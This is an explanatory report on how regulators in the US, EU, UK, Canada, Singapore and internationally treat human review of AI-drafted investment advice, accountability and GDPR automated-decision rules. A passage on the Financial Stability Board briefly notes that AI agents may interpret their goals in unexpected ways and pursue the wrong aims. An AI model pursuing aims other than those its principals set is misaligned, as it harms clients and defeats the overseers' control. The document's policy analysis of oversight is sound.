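### The SEC regulates the advice more than the review

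Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty. It must give advice in their best interest and must not put its own interests ahead of theirs. Broker-dealers have a similar but separate obligation under Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since June 2020. When they make a recommendation to a retail customer, they must have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in that particular customer's best interest.

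Neither duty explicitly requires a human reviewer. Robo-advisers registered with the SEC have managed retail accounts for more than a decade, many without anyone approving individual trades. The law therefore permits firms to provide advice without human review if they can still meet their duties.

These requirements are harder to meet than they sound because of what the firm has to know about the customer. Regulation Best Interest requires a broker-dealer to consider a customer's "investment profile", which includes her need for ready cash and anything else she tells the firm in connection with a recommendation. This client told a person at the firm that she needed 60,000 dollars in cash for the mortgage, so the firm could hardly defend the move to 80% in shares by explaining that its software never received the information. An adviser's review isn't compulsory, but for this client it is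 the only safeguard in the firm's process that could have connected her phone call to the recommendation.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed requiring broker-dealers and investment advisers to look for conflicts of interest in their use of predictive data analytics, a broad category that covered software for predicting or guiding investors' behaviour. If a tool put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and telling investors about it would not have been enough. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

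The proposal addressed a problem that reviewers are badly placed to catch, though it would not have given the client a reviewer. A tool that leaned towards share funds because of their higher fees could still write letters that each looked defensible. Existing duties still forbid a firm from favouring itself in this way, but with the proposal withdrawn, no dedicated rule requires it to check its software for this bias.

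### Europe looks at the inputs, Canada at the decision

The EU has a binding rule on automated advice that is older than today's language models. Under the regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm that uses an automated system for all or part of its advice remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. Before the trade, an adviser must also give a retail client a written statement explaining how the advice fits her preferences and objectives.

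An AI tool can easily write that statement. For the retirement account, it would explain fluently how 80% in shares suited a client with the aims on file. The firm would then have the document the law requires, but its conclusion about the client would be wrong even though it described the record accurately.

In a public statement of 30 May 2024, ESMA explained how the existing rules apply to AI. It reminded firms that their management bodies remain responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. It was also concerned about staff using public chatbots for work, with or without their managers' knowledge, which approval queues cannot detect. It warned that firms and clients may rely too heavily on AI and neglect human judgement.

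ESMA wants firms to check the accuracy of the information that goes into an AI system and to assess afterwards the information it has given clients. ESMA does not ask for approval of each output. Firms should also keep records of how they use AI, including the data sources, the algorithms and later changes to them.

The input check would help the client more than a second signature on her letter. If the firm asked advisers to confirm, before each run of the tool, that they had entered every recent client conversation, her adviser would have a specific reason to add the mortgage. But an adviser can confirm that a record is complete as carelessly as he can approve a letter.

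The Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) published Staff Notice and Consultation 11-348 in December 2024 to explain how existing securities law applies to AI, without changing that law. They distinguished between AI that supports a registered adviser's decisions and AI that makes decisions for clients. They doubted that AI making decisions for clients could consistently meet an adviser's obligations, including the duty to make suitability decisions that put the client's interest first.

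In practice, this is close to having a human in the loop for suitability. The adviser may use the draft as a starting point, but he has to decide whether 80% in shares suits this client, and the firm should be able to explain why. The tool's recommendation alone would be a weak explanation. This suitability review directs his attention to the part of the draft that is wrong, unlike Hong Kong's check for factual accuracy.

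The Canadian position partly rests on how capable AI was in late 2024, and that argument weakens as models improve. A better model may judge suitability from the record more reliably than the adviser can. But it still can't account for a phone call that nobody recorded, so the case for keeping the adviser involved depends less on the quality of the model than on how much of the firm's information is in the record.

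### IOSCO gives supervisors questions to ask

IOSCO has no power over individual firms, and its May 2026 toolkit is for its members. One of its directors said on the IA's podcast *IA talks AI* (2026) that IOSCO has about 130 members, which are responsible for 99% of the world's capital markets. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes the toolkit's three layers: areas of risk for supervisors to consider, tools for examining how firms manage those risks, and indicators for tracking how widely firms use AI. IOSCO also published the tools as a separate extract that inspectors can take on visits.

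A supervisor can judge a system's risk by its nature and complexity, the level of human oversight, and the possible effects on clients and the market. The Mondaq bulletin quotes IOSCO's concern that people may struggle to spot unintended behaviour in a complex system or trace its cause. A language model that writes advice letters would score badly on complexity, since it can produce convincing but wrong statements and its developers can't fully specify its behaviour in advance. A simple formula that sets the share of bonds by age would score well, though it too would be wrong for the client with the mortgage.

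On oversight, the supervisor asks whether a person would notice a problem and could resolve it before anyone is harmed. This test is more demanding than classifying the system on IOSCO's four-level scale. The retirement tool counts as human-in-the-loop, but it fails the test if the adviser works only from the client's record. A supervisor who accepted the label would then be crediting the firm with a safeguard that doesn't work.

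The third factor covers the market as well as the client. Supervisors may expect more of a large, systemically important institution, even when an AI use carries low or medium risk, because the institution's mistakes can spread. They may also look at how many firms depend on the same supplier. If 20 firms used the same advice tool and it moved all their older clients into shares in the same week, each adviser would review letters that looked reasonable but could not see the combined effect on prices, so the supervisor has to look for that risk.

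IOSCO accepts that human oversight is widely considered effective against hallucination, but it warns more clearly than most of the other texts that overseers may be prone to automation bias, over-rely on AI, and be unable to oversee some of a system's processes adequately. Firms can also make a model consult approved documents before it answers, or have several models debate a response, but IOSCO notes that such techniques don't fully eliminate hallucination.

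Supervisors should therefore examine the person overseeing the AI system as well as the system itself. According to Mondaq, firms' governance should consider whether that person has the necessary capabilities and understands the system's design and limitations, and whether there is enough accountability for the oversight. An inspector at the adviser's firm could ask him what information the tool doesn't receive. If he believed that it read everything in the firm's files, he would have little reason to consult the call notes, which it never sees.

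It is harder to question the adviser about accountability, because the people who gave him forty drafts and an hour to read them may be responsible. An inspector would learn more by asking the adviser's manager who set that workload and whether anyone at the firm has the job of checking that the reviews work.

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and IOSCO suggest that checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage generative AI, and that institutions must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. This is persuasive for a tool that drafts thousands of letters, because someone with that responsibility could notice that call notes never reach the tool and fix the problem for every client, whereas an adviser can correct only the letters in his own queue.

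But the argument is a better reason to add responsibility for the process than to remove the adviser. Until the firm fixes how information is shared, he is the only person who knows about this client's mortgage. Even a well-run process will miss some facts that clients mention in conversation, and the person who heard them is often best placed to stop the trade.

In its final guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board tries to match the form of oversight to how AI is used. People might approve every decision in some cases, such as medical insurance claims, and respond only to alerts in others, according to La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos*. CNA reports that firms using AI agents should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval. The board dropped its June draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees"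 and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

Whether anyone reviewed the retirement account's trades would depend on what triggers a review. A firm might require approval for any trade above 100,000 dollars, or for any client within five years of retirement. Moving the account from 40% to 80% in shares means buying 80,000 dollars' worth, so only the second trigger would require approval.

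## Who is accountable when a reviewer approves a wrong output?

Suppose the adviser approves the move to 80% in shares, share prices fall by 30%, and the client who needed $60,000 for her mortgage complains. If the advice was unsuitable, the firm owes her compensation, whether a person or a language model drafted it. Who inside the firm has to answer for the mistake is a separate question, and the answer affects how much the firm spends on preventing the next one.

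The AI tool can't be held accountable, because nobody can sue or prosecute it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, cites confirmation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, that AI systems have no legal personality. Financial rules instead place responsibility on the reviewer, a senior executive, and the firm's process for controlling its models.

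| Where responsibility falls | What the rules expect | What could go wrong with the retirement account |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser | Skill and care in his own work | He approves the draft without looking at his call notes. |
| The head of advice | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her part of the firm | She gives advisers forty drafts to clear in ten minutes. |
| The model process | Testing, approval and monitoring of the tool | Nobody tests what the tool does when a planned withdrawal is missing from the record. |

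All three failures could lie behind the same letter, and a regulator doesn't have to choose between them.

### What the adviser answers for

In the UK, the FCA's conduct rules cover almost everyone who does financial work at a regulated firm, and one rule requires them to act with due skill, care and diligence. The firm must also certify every year that an adviser is fit to do the job. An adviser who had heard about the mortgage, had ten minutes to review the draft and approved it without thinking would struggle to defend himself.

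If the reviewer had only fifteen seconds per draft, his accountability is less clear. He could have refused to approve letters he hadn't read, and the rules arguably required him to. But refusing would have meant stopping the firm's advice business for the morning on his own initiative, and the person who set the workload had much more power to change it.

### The senior manager regime and "reasonable steps"

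The UK introduced its Senior Managers Regime because regulators found it hard to tie failures at banks to individual executives after the 2008 financial crisis. A firm now assigns each key area of its business to a senior manager, whom the FCA must approve, and a Statement of Responsibilities sets out what that manager is accountable for. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to prevent regulatory breaches in their areas.

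The executive is liable for a breach only if the regulator shows that she was responsible for the area and didn't do what someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to do. One unsuitable letter is therefore weak evidence against the head of advice. The regulator would have a much stronger case if she had received reports that her advisers approved nearly every draft within seconds, and had done nothing. If she had tested the advisers by planting errors in drafts, seen that they missed most of them and hired more staff, she would have a good defence even though this client's letter got through.

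In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer platform, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. It found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform. An executive who buys an AI advice tool and accepts the vendor's claims about its accuracy takes a similar risk.

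TSB itself paid £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much as Abarca. Still, a public finding against an executive can end their career, while a fine of that size means little to a large bank's staff.

### The Consumer Duty looks at what happened to the client

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, applies to the firm as a whole and requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must offer products that meet customers' needs and provide fair value, communicate in a way that lets customers make informed decisions, and avoid causing foreseeable harm.

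The Duty doesn't guarantee investment returns, so a client with no need for cash could lose 30% on a suitable portfolio without the firm having done anything wrong. But the harm to the woman with the mortgage was foreseeable because she had told the firm about her plans. A record of an adviser approving her letter would do little to help the firm.

Firms also have to monitor customers' outcomes, which can expose errors that no reviewer would notice in a single letter. For example, the firm could look for clients who sold shares at a loss within two years of moving into them. If many were close to retirement, the head of advice would have a reason to question the tool. Her response would then help determine whether she had taken reasonable steps herself.

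### Where human control becomes hard to prove

The FCA's board commissioned the Mills Review in January 2026, and Sheldon Mills, then one of its executive directors, published it on 6 July after receiving 140 written submissions. He describes five stages of autonomy, based on a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, and names each after the person's role. For each stage, he judges how well the existing rules work.

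| The person's role | What the AI does | Senior Managers Regime | Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Carries out a defined task on request | Works well | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works well | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, while the person decides | Works well, but people may need to challenge the output effectively | Works well, with some questions about fair value and suitability |
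| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder | Consent and understanding are harder to show |
| Observer | Acts within agreed limits while the person monitors | Meaningful human control is hard to show, and accountability is harder to exercise | Good outcomes are hard to show, and existing forms of consent may not be enough |

("Consultant" is a confusing label. It means that the AI consults the person.)

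On this scale, an adviser who reads the draft, decides for himself and enters the orders is a consultant. If he clicks "approve" and the system sends the orders, he is an approver. IOSCO calls this second arrangement human-in-the-loop. Mills finds that oversight becomes harder at this stage, even though many firms present it as their main safeguard. The problem is most serious at the observer stage, where a firm may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

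Mills rates how well the rules can assign and test responsibility, not how many errors people catch. In the FCA's credit experiment, many participants missed serious faults, although it was clear who had made each choice. The Senior Managers Regime can therefore "work well" at the consultant stage even when the reviews work badly. Mills does list over-reliance and weak challenge among the risks at that stage.

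At the later stages, he warns that a regulator may be unable to work out who was in practice responsible for an AI decision, and that the executive who is formally responsible may be unable to exercise meaningful control. Opaque models contribute to this, as does model drift, in which performance changes as the world changes. Long supply chains also contribute. If one company's language model writes the advice, another's software picks the funds and a third's places the orders, the head of advice may have to answer for a result that she can't trace.

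Mills thinks the gap could narrow because future models may be easier to explain, and better tools for checking models before and after launch could help senior managers take reasonable steps. Neither development would settle how much checking is enough, which many of the firms he consulted wanted to know. None of these firms argued for changing the regime's basic model of accountability.

### Seven recommendations and the FCA's reply

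Mills addressed seven recommendations to the FCA's board and executives, who decide whether to adopt them:

1. Review within three to six months how general-purpose chatbots affect people's finances, and whether the boundary of FCA regulation needs to change.
2. Coordinate more closely with other authorities, in the UK and abroad, on AI risks that spread across firms.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and clarify or adapt the rules on accountability and consumer protection.
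4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can assess the models and systems firms use.
5. Lead work on a framework for AI agents in finance, covering their identity, authority and liability.
6. Give the FCA's supervisors AI tools that can detect harm and patterns across many firms.
7. Develop a trusted AI service, in the public interest, that helps people to manage their money.

The third matters most for human review. Under it, the FCA would explain how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps, and would expect firms to test AI systems in use as well as before launch. Firms would also need controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected limits. Under the fifth, a client's instructions to an agent would need a defined scope and a way to withdraw them. For example, a client could let an agent rebalance her account but not raise her share holding above 50%.

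On the day of publication, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said that Mills's seven recommendations built on work already under way, but he didn't commit the board to any of them. He credited the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime with helping the FCA keep pace with AI. The FCA also promised to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes as guidance in place of new rules. According to The Paypers, the examples have since been published.

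Examples help an executive who has no idea where to start, but they are less useful in borderline cases. If she learns that another firm reviews every letter, she still doesn't know whether reviewing half of them would be a breach.

The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, had asked for more help with this while Mills was collecting evidence. Its *Response to UK FCA Mills Review* supports using existing rules rather than a separate AI rulebook, but calls "operational clarity" the critical issue. This means practical explanations of how the rules apply as AI becomes more autonomous, including how the senior manager regime treats dependence on outside AI suppliers. Suppose a supplier updates its language model and the advice tool starts recommending more shares. The head of advice needs to know whether reasonable steps include testing every update before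 it goes live, or whether she can rely on her advisers to notice the change.

Detailed guidance has a drawback too. If the FCA published a list of reasonable steps, many firms would take only those steps, even where another was obviously needed. The current vagueness forces executives to think about their own tools, but it may also lead cautious ones to avoid AI that would help their clients. As a middle course, the FCA could specify the evidence it wants, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and let firms decide how to produce it.

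Firms can do some of this now. *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they map their "autonomy footprint", meaning where they use AI and how far it acts alone. A head of advice who has never seen such a map can hardly claim to have controlled the firm's use of AI.

The UK government is also changing the regime, for reasons that go well beyond AI. According to *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, the reforms will need primary legislation and aim to give firms more flexibility while keeping strong standards of accountability. The government has also consulted on extending the regime to appointed representatives, which are businesses that sell or advise under another firm's authorisation. Many small advice businesses operate this way, and for them the change could put a named executive much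 closer to the person who approves an output.

### Who answers for the model

Model risk management, a firm's process for testing, approving and monitoring its models, makes people responsible who may never see a client's letter. The main UK text for banks is the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking them by risk, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly.

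SS1/23 also requires a bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework, which links model risk to the Senior Managers Regime. If nobody tested how the advice tool handled missing withdrawals, that manager might have to explain why. SS1/23 defines models to include systems with qualitative outputs, so a bank can't exclude the advice tool just because it produces a letter instead of a number. Addleshaw Goddard reports that UK regulators think SS1/23, the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime can already cover AI.

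In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three agencies revised in April 2026, states that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance". The agencies say they excluded these models because they are novel and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*.

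The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI, so it applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a language model that writes advice letters. It also excludes simple rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, which probably include the 60% limit on shares for clients near retirement. Changing that limit could do as much damage as changing the model.

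Under the guidance, banks' own risk management and governance practices should determine the right controls for tools outside its scope. Existing law still applies, including the securities rules on advice. The Federal Reserve notes that supervisors may still act against legal violations, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

In practice, the exclusion changes less than it seems to, because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. It states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for not complying. The exclusion's larger effect is to leave banks without a shared description of good practice for validating advice tools. A bank validating a credit model can follow the guidance and expect its examiner to recognise the method.

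Trade press commentators disagree about how to read the agencies' silence on generative AI. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these tools out because the technology is evolving too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because governance doesn't apply to it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* focuses more on what banks now have to work out alone, especially for AI agents. Both can be right, since a bank still needs controls and its executives will have to defend the ones they choose without an official text to rely on.

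They could still reasonably borrow from the guidance. It recommends "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed. These experts need relevant expertise, independence from the people who built the model, and enough standing in the organisation to make changes happen. AXA Rosenberg's board had no one like this. The idea applies whether the model produces a risk estimate or a paragraph of English.

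### Writing down who is responsible

In its June 2026 consultation, the Financial Stability Board proposed that firms choose the form of human oversight based on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. Its list includes approval of every decision, but also some forms that don't involve individual outputs. A "kill switch" lets people halt the system or restrict what it does. A "human-in-command" decides how much autonomy the system has and sets its limits. The adviser isn't in a position to do that job, so it would fall to the head of advice or someone above her.

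The board also proposed that firms document who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, for example in a table of names and duties. The people who monitor a system after launch should not be the ones who designed it, since designers may be slow to see faults in their own work. Training should fit the stage each person is responsible for. When a firm buys a tool, it should ask what oversight the supplier will provide, including when the supplier releases a new version.

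Such a table could help the client with the mortgage if it named someone responsible for getting call notes into the tool. If it named only the adviser, it would mainly help the firm decide whom to blame.

The draft also suggests that firms investigate overseers who always approve an AI agent's recommendations unchanged, and look into overrides that may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong aims. The firm and the individuals in charge remain ultimately accountable, even where software does most of the monitoring. Neither the draft nor the final version of October 2026 is binding.

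Singapore has taken a similar approach, with more emphasis on firms' leadership. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. The guidelines would also have firms keep an inventory of their AI and apply controls, including human oversight, throughout each system's life. Firms would get twelve months to adapt once the guidelines were final.

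Under the proposal, firms would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. A firm might rate its reliance on its advice tool as low, and choose lighter controls, because an adviser approves every letter. That rating would be wrong if the adviser spent only fifteen seconds on each letter, because the firm would then be relying on the tool almost completely.

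### Is accountability worth more than a person in each loop?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that in May 2026, Bank of England and Financial Stability Board executives suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. Their view is persuasive because the head of advice can hire reviewers, slow the tool down or pay for software that adds call notes to client records, and the adviser cannot, however carefully he reads. At Citigroup, the missing control was a block on the total value of a basket, and only someone with authority over the firm's systems could have installed it.

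But accountability mostly comes after the harm, and only if someone discovers it. The head of advice may answer for an unsuitable letter three years later, after the client has sold shares at a loss to pay off her mortgage. If the market rises instead and she never complains, nobody will answer for the letter.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who built it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

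One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of an indicator light in the control room. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Citigroup's trader was in a comparable position, because the screen seemed to confirm the mistaken order.

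Elish also discusses the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions and made serious mistakes. Elish argues that because of automation, they had less practice at flying by hand and had to take over when flying was hardest. An adviser who has approved thousands of sound drafts could be just as unprepared for the first dangerous one.

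The adviser who has ten minutes to review forty drafts closely fits her description. His approval does little to protect the client, but it records him as the approver. If the firm later disciplines him and keeps the same workload, it has used him as a crumple zone.

Regulators can also hold the firm and its executives accountable. They fined Citigroup for its weak controls, even though a trader had made the typing mistake. The Senior Managers Regime requires the regulator to ask what the executive did before the failure.

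It could also move the crumple zone from the adviser up to the executive. Mills expects accountability at the observer stage to stay clear but become harder to exercise, which is close to what Elish describes. An executive whose supplier changes a model without warning may have little more control over the result than the adviser has. The comparison is limited, though, because the executive, unlike the adviser, could usually have refused to let the tool act alone or insisted on a contract that required notice of every update.

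Supporters of personal liability reply that it makes executives fund real controls. Mills suggests such liability could discourage firms from pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and treating fines as a business expense.

An adviser who handles 40 drafts a day for 250 days a year approves 10,000 a year. If a ten-minute review costs 20 dollars and a glance costs 50 cents, reviewing every draft properly costs 200,000 dollars a year and glancing at them costs 5,000. If glancing also brings a 5% chance each year of a 2-million-dollar fine, the expected fine is 100,000 dollars a year. A firm that cared only about money would accept that risk to save 195,000 dollars a year on reviews.

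The head of advice, by contrast, receives little of that saving. If she faced the same 5% chance of losing her career, she would have about a 40% chance of losing it within ten years, so she has good reason to spend the firm's money on proper reviews.

The argument depends on that 5%. If the chance of personal consequences were 0.1% a year, her risk over ten years would be about 1%, and she might well ignore it. Enforcement against individuals is also slow. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failure, and an executive can change jobs several times in that time.

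Holding executives liable can also encourage the wrong measures. A worried executive may adopt whatever makes her look careful, such as longer policies, more signatures and a daily form on which each adviser declares that he reviewed every draft properly. The form costs almost nothing and shifts the blame back to the adviser, so liability can create the crumple zone that the regime was supposed to prevent.

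Whether that happens depends largely on what regulators accept as reasonable steps. Firms will produce signed forms if those are enough. But a form won't help the executive if a regulator asks how many planted errors the advisers caught and what she did when the number was low.

It would be fair to divide responsibility according to who could have prevented the error. Suppose an adviser approves an AI tool's mistaken recommendation to move a client to 80% in shares. If he had ten minutes and his call notes, most of the fault is his. If he had fifteen seconds, the fault lies mainly with the head of advice who set that pace. If he had entered the planned withdrawal in the client's record but the tool ignored it, the people who tested and approved the tool have the most to explain.

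## When does the law treat a decision as automated although a person signed it?

In the EU and the UK, data protection law gives people extra rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. A firm can't avoid the resulting duties just by having someone sign. If the adviser clicks "approve" on the retirement draft without reading it, a regulator may conclude that the software made the decision.

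These data protection laws apply to every industry that handles personal data. Unlike the suitability rules, they let a client find out how the firm used her data and ask a person to reconsider the decision. The EU's AI Act also imposes duties on companies that build or use certain AI systems, even if a careful person makes the final decision.

### Why a token review doesn't count in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about individuals. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), explained that the article applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her in a "similarly significant" way.

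Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a decision can fall under it even if a person was involved, according to joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. A firm can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result. For the involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

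The authorities also give an example of a review that counts, in which a person reviews software's recommendation about someone and takes other factors into account before deciding. An adviser who checks the retirement draft against his call notes does this. One who spends fifteen seconds on the draft may have the authority and competence, but he considers almost none of the data.

The GDPR doesn't define "similarly significant". Its preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. The authorities look at how much a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, and how long the effect lasts. By that standard, doubling the proportion of a 61-year-old's retirement savings invested in shares is probably significant, while a 50-dollar adjustment is not.

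The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, although the article uses the word "right". The prohibition applies whether or not the person complains. A firm may still let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Expressing her point of view could help the retirement client most, because she could mention the mortgage again.

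### How a credit score became a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

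If the court had accepted this argument, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation of her score. SCHUFA wouldn't have owed her an explanation of an automated decision, because it wouldn't have counted as making one. The lender couldn't have explained the score, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The court instead held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's software produced that probability, or score, automatically. The score significantly affected the applicant because, as the German court handling the case had found, banks almost always refused a loan when it was too low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

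This reasoning makes any signature by a bank employee on the refusal letter largely irrelevant, because SCHUFA had already made the decision that the court examined, and nobody there had reviewed it.

Under the ruling, a scoring company can still issue credit scores if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies and the company provides the safeguards that go with it. The German court doubted that national law supplied a valid exception, because that law regulated how lenders used scores but not how companies calculated them.

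Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the outcome depended on the factual finding that banks rarely lent to people with low scores. If banks had often lent to such people after reading their applications, the score would have been one piece of evidence among several, and the court might not have called it a decision.

### What the ruling might mean for an adviser who nearly always agrees

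SCHUFA concerned a lender and a separate scoring company, so applying it to an investment adviser is an inference. But if the firm's advisers approve 990 of every 1,000 drafts, the drafts seem to play the "determining role" that the court found the score played in lending. The court also worried that a narrow reading would let companies circumvent Article 22, which a firm could easily do if an unread approval were enough.

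The comparison works best if the firm buys its tool from an outside supplier and can't explain the recommendations. The client would then be in OQ's position, with one company making the decision and another holding the information that explains it. If the firm built the tool itself, it both makes the decision and holds that information, so the gap in protection that troubled the court is much smaller.

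It is also impossible to tell from a 99% approval rate alone whether the tool is good or the reviewer isn't checking the drafts. In the earlier worked example, where 2% of drafts were defective, a perfect reviewer would approve 980 of every 1,000, the example's imperfect reviewers would approve 939, and someone who never looked would approve all 1,000.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggested a better test when the UK still applied the EU's rule. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. On this view, an adviser can approve 98% of drafts without his decisions counting as solely automated, if his notes show what he checked. The ICO also wanted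 reviewers to be confident that their employer wouldn't penalise them for overriding the system.

The inference is weaker for the retirement client because, in the original example, she makes the last decision by accepting the adviser's recommendation. OQ had no say in whether the lender refused her. A court might still find that the client had little basis for disagreeing with a fluent letter from a professional. The case for applying Article 22 is stronger if the client has given the firm standing permission to trade, because the adviser's approval is then the only human decision left.

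If Article 22 did apply, the firm could probably still use the tool by relying on the client's consent or its contract with her, but she could ask for a person to reconsider the recommendation. If the review before the trades was a sham, she could therefore claim a real one afterwards, though share prices may have fallen by then.

### An explanation the client can use

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out how the firm reached it. The CJEU addressed this problem in February 2025, in a case about a 10-euro-a-month phone contract. The operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was actually good, according to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

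An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by giving her neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that judgment then asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

The CJEU press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports the ruling that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used, and how. The algorithm alone is not enough because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

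For the retirement account, such an explanation might list her age, income, retirement date and questionnaire answers, and add that the tool would have recommended 35% in shares (an invented figure) if she had planned a large withdrawal. She would probably spot the problem at once, because she knows about the mortgage and can see that it isn't listed. The adviser has a harder task, because he has to remember something that isn't on the screen while reading his fortieth draft.

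In the FCA's credit experiment, participants noticed the ignored income more often when they saw only the data. The CJEU based its reading on the statute rather than on psychology, but the experiment suggests that a plain account of the data may well be the more useful explanation too.

The ruling also limits the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA had used. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. An investment firm therefore couldn't refuse to explain a decision just because its supplier keeps the model confidential.

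These rights give firms a reason to insist that a person made the decision. If a court accepts that the adviser genuinely reviewed the draft, the firm may not owe the client this explanation, even if the review missed her mortgage.

### The UK replaced the ban with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK has moved from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

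Under the new law, a decision counts as solely automated when "no meaningful human involvement" went into it, so the quality of the review matters. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A retirement tool that estimates a client's tolerance for risk is profiling that client.

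The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, giving an adviser a working "reject" button would be enough, even if the adviser never used it. For ordinary companies, Parliament chose wording that requires involvement, so an unused opportunity shouldn't be enough.

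When a significant decision is solely automated, the firm must give the person information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to especially sensitive data, such as health information. If the retirement tool used the client's medical history to estimate how long her savings must last, the firm would need her explicit consent or have to meet narrower legal conditions involving a substantial public interest.

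Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare certain kinds of review to be meaningful or not. They could strengthen the test, for example by declaring that approving drafts in batches is not meaningful review, or weaken it by accepting a review that a court would have thought inadequate.

### What the UK regulator expects from each review

The ICO published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (the letters stand for automated decision-making), the reviewer should:

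- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
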